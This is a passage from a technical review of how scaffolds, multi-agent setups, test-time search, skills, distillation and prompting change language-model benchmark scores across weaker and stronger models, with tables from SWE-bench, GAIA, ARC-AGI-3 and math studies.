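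The calculation also has to include planning and a set of optional written guides, which helped somewhat, and general-purpose subagents, which hurt. If these three add a net 1.75 points, the separate effects sum exactly to the complete agent's result. If they add more, the agent's parts overlap on balance, and if they add less, the parts reinforce each other.

Even an exact match wouldn't show that the parts are independent. Compression alone cut the text that Qwen3.7-Max read by 54% and its number of steps by 41%. The complete agent read 16% more than the minimal one and took 28% more steps, so compression probably had much less effect in it, perhaps because subagents keep their own records. If compression's harm largely disappeared in the complete agent, that positive interaction could offset an overlap of similar size between tools and specialised subagents. Hu and colleagues could have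 settled the question by testing those two together without compression, but they tested no pairs.

### Totals and pairs

The same problem affects any comparison between a complete system and the sum of its parts. For the other studies, the totals look like this:

| Experiment | Sum of separate gains | Gain together |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, five parts, 8 billion parameters, first run | 0.283 | 0.163 |
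| Liu, five parts, 70 billion parameters | 0.232 | 0.271 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three tools | 59.5 points | 40.75 points |
| Levy and colleagues, ranking | 47% | 17% |
| Levy and colleagues, faithfulness | 28% | 32% |

In the second row, the parts raised the score more together than separately, but this doesn't justify keeping all of them, because an agent with only tools and reflection scored higher than the complete agent.

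Pairs of components are more informative. The strongest case of overlap is between compiler feedback and search, two tools that supply much the same information. The best evidence of interference comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where planning lowered the score on both benchmarks and the complete agent scored lower than tools alone over ten runs. Some additions had almost independent effects, such as memory and reflection on the same model. Reinforcement between components is the least certain of the four patterns, because the effect in the clearest example shrank by about two thirds when the experiment was repeated.

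The largest gains in the agent experiments came from parts that let the model get new information by searching, compiling or comparing a program with the original. Parts that only guide the model's thinking had smaller effects, which varied with the task and the model. That may be why they interfered on a small model and did not help Claude Haiku 4.5. This explanation is untested because none of these experiments systematically compared the two kinds of part across several strong models.

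## Scaffold gains in weaker and stronger models

Researchers have compared whole scaffolds across strong models more often than individual parts of them, and the results seem to conflict. Some find that a good scaffold matters less as models improve, while others find that it matters more.

Two hypotheses could explain these results. The compensation hypothesis is that a scaffold does things a weak model can't do reliably, such as keeping track of a plan, so stronger models need it less. The amplification hypothesis is that a scaffold provides tools and procedures that only a capable model can use well, so stronger models gain more from it.

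Both can be true at once. Let $m$ be the share of tasks that a model fails alone but could solve with what the scaffold supplies, and let $u$ be the chance that the model manages to use it. If the scaffold spoils no tasks, the gain is $m \times u$. Compensation means that $m$ falls as models improve, and amplification means that $u$ rises. Here are some made-up values:

| Model | Gain on easy tasks | Gain on hard tasks |
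|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% × 50% = 30 points | 40% × 5% = 2 points |
| Medium | 30% × 80% = 24 points | 40% × 30% = 12 points |
| Strong | 5% × 95% = about 5 points | 40% × 80% = 32 points |

As models get stronger, the gain shrinks on the easy tasks because the strong model rarely needs help. It grows on the hard tasks, where all three models need help equally often, because the strong model uses the help better. If real scaffolds behave like this, differences in task difficulty may explain the conflicting results.

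### Issue repair and open-ended programming

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of a scaffold and also compared two complete scaffolds, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the much richer OpenCode. They ran this comparison on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, which they ranked by a public index of coding ability.

In the first benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, models try to fix problems that users reported in real software. On 300 of these issues, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. In the DeepSeek series, OpenCode helped the weakest model (R1) very little and the middle ones most. With the strongest, V4-Pro, the two scaffolds scored 34.3% and 33.7%, a difference of two issues.

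R1 made about 8 tool calls per issue in OpenCode, compared with 35 for the next model up, so it barely used the scaffold. V4-Pro made 70 calls per issue but could do almost as well without OpenCode.

The decline among the Qwen models amounts to ten issues out of 300. If the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on a fifth of the issues, each lead would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the decline would be within the noise. Hu and colleagues also collected scores from the public leaderboard of a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the decline is larger. The table shows how many points three richer scaffolds added to mini-SWE-agent's score:

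| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (score) | 52.80 | 64.93 | 67.60 |
| SWE-agent | +9.60 | +4.07 | – |
| OpenHands | +13.60 | +5.47 | – |
| Tools | +10.40 | +7.47 | +5.60 |

All three gains also shrink in log-odds (the OpenHands gain falls from 0.57 to 0.25), so the percentage scale doesn't explain the decline. But leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment and may differ in more than the scaffold.

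The other two benchmarks are more open-ended. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds whole programs, and in GitTaskBench, it uses an existing code repository to carry out a practical task. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro consistently did better with OpenCode. On the 54 GitTaskBench tasks, the benefit from OpenCode started with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

OpenCode helped the two strongest models more on ProgramBench than on issue repair. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, it added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2.67 and 0.6 on issue repair. Since the models and scaffolds are the same, the difference probably comes from the tasks.

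Hu and colleagues point out that issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, whereas rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines. They also suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, which has received a lot of attention in the industry. In that case, OpenCode's shrinking lead would come from practice at one kind of task and would be weak evidence of how stronger models use scaffolds on other tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of this training from that of greater general ability, because the newer models in each series are both stronger and more likely to have been trained this way.

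### A failed prediction on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction before collecting any data: the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each on five models with three scaffolds:

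- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater has one copy of the model plan, another act, and a third judge whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan first, which a fresh copy then carries out.

The table gives the difference between the best and the worst scaffold for each model, in points. A technical fault ended some of the Claude runs early, and Starace analysed the results both without those runs and with them counted as wrong:

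| Model | Easier, without faulty runs | Easier, counted wrong | Harder, without faulty runs | Harder, counted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 13 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Without the faulty runs, the prediction holds for the Claude models on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones, where the strongest model has the largest gap. If the faulty runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap doesn't fall steadily as the models get stronger at either difficulty level.

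The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library couldn't read. It affected 314 runs, all using one of the two planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong makes the planning scaffolds look worse than they are. Leaving them out probably makes the scaffolds look better than they are, because the fault tended to occur in runs so long that the software had removed earlier steps, and long runs are more common on difficult questions. The true gap for Opus on the harder questions is probably between 14 and 28 points.

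A second problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so only the planning scaffolds can be compared with equal tools. On the harder questions, excluding the faulty runs, planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The gap between these two scaffolds therefore shrinks sharply as the Claude models get stronger, even on harder questions.

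However, a shrinking gap between the best and worst scaffolds is not necessarily evidence of compensation, because a scaffold can widen the gap by lowering a weaker model's score. The best-minus-worst gap was also misleading in Wang and Huang's experiment on small models. Haiku's gap is large because it did badly with planner-then-executor. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with this scaffold, half its score with ReAct. On the harder questions, the scaffold raised the scores of Sonnet, Opus and Gemini by 17 to 27 points over ReAct but did not improve Haiku's. This fits amplification better, since the weakest model seems unable to use a scaffold that helps stronger ones.

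Starace planned to let the models reason before answering but turned this off to control costs, and Hu and colleagues also ran their models in non-thinking mode. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may add less when the model already plans in its own reasoning, just as step-by-step prompts added nothing to reasoning models in ReasonLab. The strongest models could therefore gain less from scaffolds in normal use, with reasoning on.

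### Adding agents to a stronger agent

Some scaffolds run several copies of a model and combine their work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four such multi-agent systems on six benchmarks, using up to nine models. In one system, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In the other three, the agents report to a coordinator, debate as equals, or do both.

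Kim and colleagues report that extra agents start to lower performance once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This supports compensation, but the averages for each benchmark show a less regular pattern. The changes are relative to the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent system | Worst multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
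| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Issue repair | above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | – | +2% | −19% |

Single agents did about equally well on web research and financial analysis, but adding agents helped far more with financial analysis. It also helped slightly on the office tasks, where single agents scored well above the supposed 45% threshold. The statistical model behind that threshold explains only 37% of the variation in scores, and the issue-repair and command-line results are based on 20 tasks each. *PACE* (2026), a later paper on multi-agent systems, objects that high and low single-agent scores come from different benchmarks, so the threshold may reflect the kind of task instead of the agent's ability.

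The structure of the tasks explains the table better. Several agents can research different aspects of a company in parallel, but crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one Minecraft example, the extra agents looked up a recipe and checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer. Some of the losses may come from these smaller budgets, and a team with more compute might avoid them.

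*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared a single agent with a multi-agent system at helping customers under a written policy. With the same simulated customer throughout, the single agent did better at every level of capability, so extra agents did not make up for a model's weakness here. Customers reveal what they want turn by turn, so the agents can't divide the work in advance. The multi-agent system was also poorly designed, because its planner never saw the tool descriptions. Only 25% of its orders to change records went through as issued, so a better system might have done more for the weak models.

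### Commercial scaffolds in METR's tests

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds that companies built for their own models with general-purpose ones. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in its own version of ReAct. It tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

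METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result. Earlier tests with other models, going back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hadn't shown major improvements from commercial scaffolds either.

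METR compared good scaffolds with one another, so these results don't show that scaffolds are unimportant for strong models. The commercial scaffolds are also designed for a user to be present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply.

METR's preliminary results also cast doubt on one of Starace's findings. In METR's tests, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. But Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, loosely modelled on Triframe, produced a large gain over ReAct for Opus 4.7 and almost none for GPT-5.5. The models and tasks differ, but the discrepancy is another reason to suspect that ReAct's different tools held Opus back on GAIA.

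### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

A scaffold can still make a large difference to a frontier model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The first, called Standard, is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The second, called Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At equal settings, the scores are:

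| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

From low effort upwards, the difference between the Provider Adapter and Standard scores shrinks as the model reasons more. The Provider Adapter scores are all close to the ceiling, so the difference can only shrink as the Standard score rises. The shrinking alone therefore doesn't show that extra reasoning makes up for lost memory.

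OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol gained 25 points, compared with 36 for Astra at maximum effort, but Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI also ran Sol's tests itself, on the public games, while Astra's scores come from a separate set. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is correct.

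A change of scaffold can easily be mistaken for progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with that scaffold.

### Task difficulty as an explanation

If difficulty relative to the model reconciles these findings, a scaffold should help most on tasks that are neither hopeless nor nearly solved. Starace's results allow a rough test of this. The table lists the gain from replacing ReAct with planner-actor-rater, in order of the score with ReAct:

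| Score with ReAct | Model and questions | Gain without faulty runs | Gain with faulty runs counted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | Haiku, harder | +19 | +11 |
| 46% | Haiku, easier | +2 | 0 |
| 52% | Sonnet, harder | +22 | +10 |
| 56% | Opus, harder | +28 | +14 |
| 66% | Sonnet, easier | +13 | +7 |
| 69% | Gemini, harder | +6 | +6 |
| 76% | GPT-5.5, harder | +2 | +2 |
| 79% | Gemini, easier | +4 | +4 |
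| 81% | GPT-5.5, easier | +3 | +3 |
| 83% | Opus, easier | −2 | −7 |

No gain exceeds 6 points when ReAct already answers more than two thirds of the questions. When ReAct answers fewer, four of the five gains are larger than that. The pattern is similar in log-odds, so it isn't just because percentages have less room to rise near the top. But all the large gains are for Claude models. If ReAct's browser suited those models badly on some questions, it would both lower their ReAct scores and raise their apparent gains.

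Other experiments show that the score without the scaffold is a poor predictor of the gain. With mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 33.7% on issue repair and 45.1% on ProgramBench. Issue repair left more room to improve, but OpenCode helped only on ProgramBench. (The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a rebuilt program can earn partial credit on ProgramBench.) In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents scored nearly the same in financial analysis and web research, but the best multi-agent system added 28 points in the first and 3 in the second.

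A model can fail many tasks for reasons the scaffold doesn't address, so $m$, as used above, can be small even when the model's score is low. Parallel agents add breadth, which is necessary for financial research but not for a crafting recipe. The Provider Adapter preserves a memory that Astra evidently needed, regardless of how well it could reason.

This account can explain almost any result after the fact, because nobody measured $m$ or $u$. It does make one falsifiable prediction, that the largest gain should move towards stronger models as tasks get harder. Among the Claude models, planner-actor-rater helped Sonnet most on the easier questions and Opus most on the harder ones, however one counts the faulty runs. In the DeepSeek series, OpenCode helped the middle models most on issue repair, while on ProgramBench only the strongest benefited consistently. Both cases fit the prediction,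 but the difference between Sonnet and Opus on the harder questions is small enough to be chance, and issue repair and ProgramBench differ in more than difficulty. A better test would use one kind of task at several levels of difficulty. Hu and colleagues ran all ten models on 70 ProgramBench tasks, of which 20 were easy, 21 medium and 29 hard. Comparing OpenCode's gains across those three groups would be a start.

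## Whether enhancements narrow the gap between small and large models

Many papers report that a small model with some enhancement beat a much larger model without it. This shows that the enhancement helps the small model a lot, but developers can usually apply it to the larger model too. Testing whether the enhancement narrows the gap requires applying it to both models. A buyer with a fixed budget would instead need to compare the two models at equal total cost.

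These comparisons can give three different answers. In the following invented example, the enhancement is to write several solutions and pick one, and each attempt costs ten times as much with the large model:

| System | Attempts per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Large, plain | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| Small, enhanced | 40 | 40 | 45% |
| Large, enhanced on the same budget | 4 | 40 | 60% |
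| Large, enhanced in the same way | 40 | 400 | 80% |

When each model gets 40 attempts, the large model leads by 35 points, up from 20 without the enhancement. On a budget of 40 per question, it leads by 15. The enhanced small model does beat the large model without the enhancement, by 5 points.

Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. In the earlier example, a constant shift in log-odds raised scores of 10%, 50% and 90% to about 21%, 70% and 95%. The gaps in log-odds stayed the same, but in percentage points the gap between the two weaker models grew from 40 to 49, while the gap between the two stronger ones shrank from 40 to 25.

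### Equal compute for a small and a large model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two models at equal total compute. The smaller was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the larger had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model gave one answer to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Because the smaller model took less compute to train and run, it could use the difference to search for better answers or revise them.

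How much that is depends on how heavily people will use the model. If the large model has $M$ times as many parameters, the small one can use

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal compute per answer. Here $R$ is the number of tokens the model will generate in ordinary use, divided by the number it saw in pretraining. The 3 is there because a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. With $M = 14$, the small model gets about 258 times its normal compute at $R = 0.16$, 63 times at $R = 0.79$, and only 16 times at $R = 22$.

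The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or when $R$ was low, while the large model usually did better on the hardest problems or when $R$ was high. Extra attempts can't help much if the right answer almost never appears among them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 3% chance even with 258 attempts.

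Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to revise answers and judge steps, and chose the best method for each level of difficulty. They didn't count the compute for estimating that difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. They also compared only two ways of using the compute budget. A medium-sized model with a moderate number of attempts might have beaten both.

By 2026, companies let customers make this choice themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three tiers, Luna, Terra and Sol, from cheapest to most expensive, each with several levels of reasoning effort. Kaliaperumal compared 15 combinations of tier and effort by their cost per task and their score on a general index. For every Terra setting, some Luna or Sol setting either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score at a lower cost. Neither the smallest nor the largest tier was best at every budget. These costs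 are prices, though, and may not be proportional to compute.

Methods can also be compared at equal waiting time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that a majority vote needed more tokens than one long chain of reasoning but could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the samples ran in parallel.

### Which model scores the answers

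*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model with search beat a much larger model without it on one math test but not on another. With a search budget of 512, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while a 405-billion-parameter one giving a single answer scored 71.4%, a difference of four problems. On the 2024 AIME, the small model solved 3 of the 30 problems and the large one solved 7.

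They did apply the same kind of search to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, with these results on MATH-500:

| Parameters | Single answer | Majority vote | Search with a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| 3 billion | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 72 billion | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| Gap, smallest to largest | 52.2 | 40.0 | 15.4 |

The gap also halved in log-odds, from 2.4 to 1.2, so this isn't just a ceiling effect.

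Voting, which uses only the model's own answers, accounts for a third of the narrowing. The rest required a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution. These scorers had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model got its 91.0% with the largest scorer and 88.0% with one of its own size. If the smallest model also used the largest scorer, more than 99% of the combined parameters were in the scorer. Its result would then show that a small model can write good solutions for a large one to choose from, but not that it can do as well without the large one.

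The scorer also complicates the compute comparison. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 3-billion-parameter Llama with search used slightly less compute than the 405-billion-parameter model to answer the questions, but they don't state whether their tally includes the scorer. If it doesn't, adding a 7-billion-parameter scorer that read every solution once would mean the small system used more compute than the large model.

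A small model can generate many right answers that are not selected without a strong scorer. When Kaliaperumal had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt 100 school problems four times each, at least one attempt was right on 79 of them. A majority vote and a verifier each picked the right answer on only 62 problems, while a single attempt was right on 58.

On harder problems, the gap grew even with a scorer. The plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% on the AIME, so it can't have led the smallest Qwen model by more than 13.3 points. With search, the larger model scored 36.7% and the smallest 10.0%, a lead of 26.7 points. But they solved only 11 and 3 problems, and because the scores are so low, the gap could shrink when measured in log-odds.

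### Imitating a stronger model

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs is another way to try to close the gap. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Factual questions gave a very different picture. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

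| Imitation data | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on broad conversations widened the larger model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while targeted imitation reduced it to 4. The raters had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Adding more conversations improved benchmark scores little or not at all, but using a larger base model improved them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models rather than on imitation.

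Distilling reasoning later proved much more effective. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3% on the AIME. Ordinary Qwen models of that size scored 13.3% and R1 scored 79.8%, so the distilled model closed three quarters of the gap.

This fits the 2023 results better than it may seem. Reasoning samples are targeted data, like the factual questions that helped models trained to imitate ChatGPT, and they show the steps as well as the answer. The newer base models probably also knew more mathematics. But worked solutions teach few facts, and the experiments on distillation at different sizes showed that the smallest models have trouble learning from long ones. Distillation also needs an already trained teacher, so it mainly helps developers catch up with an existing model.

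### Written procedures in SkillsBench

Skills are folders of written procedures, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Skills did not consistently help weaker models more. Among the fifteen models that ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, the five with the lowest scores without skills gained 16.0 points on average, the middle five 18.9 and the top five 12.3. The order is the same when gains are measured in log-odds. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points.

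Comparing pairs of models in OpenHands shows how misleading a plain opponent can be:

| Weaker and stronger model | Gap without skills | Gap with skills for both | Weaker with skills minus stronger without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, GLM 5.1 | 14.6 | 23.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 32.7 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.6 | 5.4 | +17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 | 21.6 | 25.9 | −10.1 |
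| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6 | 5.9 | +5.1 |

Li, Liu and colleagues cite the fact that MiniMax M2.7 with skills beat GLM 5.1 without them as evidence that skills can partly make up for model capacity. Yet GLM's lead is almost 9 points larger when both models have skills than when neither does. Of the five gaps, only the one between the Claude models narrows, and changes of a few points on 87 tasks may be due to chance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, makes a similar claim from an earlier edition of the benchmark. It calls skills "compute equalizers" because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.7% with them, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them.

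Changing the scaffold can reverse even the Claude result. Opus 4.7 with skills scored 61.2% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 14 points above Sonnet in OpenHands. Sonnet might also do better in Claude Code, but the benchmark doesn't include that combination.

Skills may help models of all sizes less in practice than in tests. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill for the task, whereas a working agent must choose from whatever library it has. When three strong models wrote their own skills for SkillsBench, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills.

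### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more performance from the same compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the same investment. The largest investor gains a new capability first, and by the time others gain it, that investor has moved further ahead.

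Suppose that scores rise by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. A developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival then has a constant lead in score, however efficient both become. The rival reaches any given score about 3.3 years after the leader if efficiency rises fourfold a year, and two years after if it rises tenfold a year. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the delay without narrowing the gap in scores. For a dangerous capability, the delay matters more than the lead in score, because the rival eventually reaches the capability despite that lead.

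OpenAI's 2026 models illustrate both effects. GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, at a fifth of its price per token. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks, according to Kaliaperumal, including 7 of the 10 that cover agentic or professional work. But it did much worse at recalling details from long texts (41.3% against 81.5%). OpenAI also released a stronger model, Sol, on the same day as Luna. Better pretraining may explain part of Luna's improvement.

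The argument changes if developers don't have the same enhancements. If enhancements multiply the leader's effective compute by 10 and the rival's by 3, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 100 to about 330. If those multipliers are reversed, it falls to 30.

A developer can preserve an advantage by keeping its training data, scorers or scaffolds private. It can also withhold its model's reasoning, which makes the model harder for others to distil. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the company LangChain in which changing only the scaffold raised a model's score on command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%. Open-source scaffolds like SemaClaw make such an advantage harder to keep.

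Public enhancements don't help all models equally, because many are designed for strong models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a Gemma model from the 2-billion-parameter class in three open scaffolds. In 53 of 54 runs, the model stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes. The best of the three scored 0.271 out of 1, while Mingbird, which they built for small models, scored 0.821. Whether an enhancement narrows or widens the gap can therefore depend on whether it was designed for weak or strong models.

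### Conditions for narrowing and widening

An enhancement narrows the gap when it gives the small model something the large model already has, and the small model can use it. Retrieval of public facts is an example, though the result depends on how the gap is measured. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, retrieval reduced the gap between the smallest and largest models on exam questions from 27.6 points to 21.3, but the ratio of their error rates barely changed.

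The gap widens when only the larger model is capable enough to use the enhancement. In 2022, for example, step-by-step prompting increased the gap between the smallest and largest PaLM models on school word problems from 13 points to almost 53.

The same enhancement can give different results depending on the difficulty of the problems, as search did on MATH-500 and the AIME. At equal cost, small models have the best chance of competing with large ones on tasks that they sometimes solve and that a cheap program can check. If the program reliably identifies right answers, the small model can make many attempts without the added cost of a large model to judge them.

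## How outside techniques become built-in behaviour

Comparing a plain model with an enhanced one assumes that the plain model lacks the enhancement. After a few releases absorption has often made this untrue, because the newer model does by itself what users once had to arrange from outside. Developers can bring this about in three ways:

- **Training data.** They include examples of the technique in use, such as solutions with every step written out.
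- **Distillation.** They run a model with the enhancement, record what the combined system does, and train a model on the records.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They reward right answers, and the model comes to use the technique because it leads to more of them.

Training data can change which models benefit from step-by-step reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size needed for it is falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models to reason this way.

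### Why the measured gain shrinks

Suppose that writing out the steps raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70%. A newer model of the same ability writes them out unprompted on a share $q$ of the questions. If those questions are typical, asking for steps now adds only

$$(1-q) \times 20 \text{ points}$$

With $q$ at 80%, the plain model scores 66% and the prompt adds 4 points. With $q$ at 100%, the prompt adds nothing. Writing out the steps still adds 20 points, but the plain model's score already includes that gain. The score would fall from 70% to 50% if something stopped the model from writing out the steps.

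If adding a technique from outside produces no gain, the model may already have it built in, or the technique may have stopped working. A researcher has to switch off the built-in version to find out which. In ReasonLab, prompts that ask for reasoning added nothing to models that already reason, but switching on GPT-5.4's own reasoning added 12.7 points.

Forecasters can easily double-count a technique that has been built into a model. Suppose a new release reasons step by step without being prompted. If forecasters multiply its improvement over an older model by the gain that step-by-step prompting gave the older model, they count the gain from that reasoning twice.

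### Step-by-step prompts and worked examples

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared three models of nearly the same size on GSM8K's school word problems. Mathstral's developers had trained it specifically for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that emphasis. The scores are percentages:

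| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Gain | Best score with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 | 74.2 |

The prompt helped Llama about six times as much as the other two. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference, because Llama's gain is also larger in log-odds, at 0.75 compared with about 0.2 for the others. On one problem about mixing drinks, Llama first gave a wrong answer, reached the right number partway through its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got it right.

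The last column also shows that worked examples, the original form of step-by-step prompting, lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. When Pushkin and colleagues used examples written by Mathstral instead of by humans, its score rose to as much as 83.6%, so most of the drop probably came from making the model imitate an unfamiliar style. Many developers still use human-written examples as the standard test for new models. A new method that scored 84% with Mathstral would look like a 10-point improvement over that baseline, even though the model already scores 84% when given only the problem.

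The three models come from 2024 and differ in more than their exposure to written reasoning, so the size of the effect is uncertain. ReasonLab found the same pattern in newer models.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

Microsoft researchers built Medprompt, one of the most elaborate prompting systems of 2023, to answer medical exam questions. For each question, it searches a database for similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then runs the model several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote.

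GPT-4 scored 78.9% on the MedQA exam questions when simply asked, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with a prompting technique called Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% with no special prompting. On eight of nine benchmarks, o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. One was a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended (98.2% against 92.7%), so memorised questions can't explain the whole lead.

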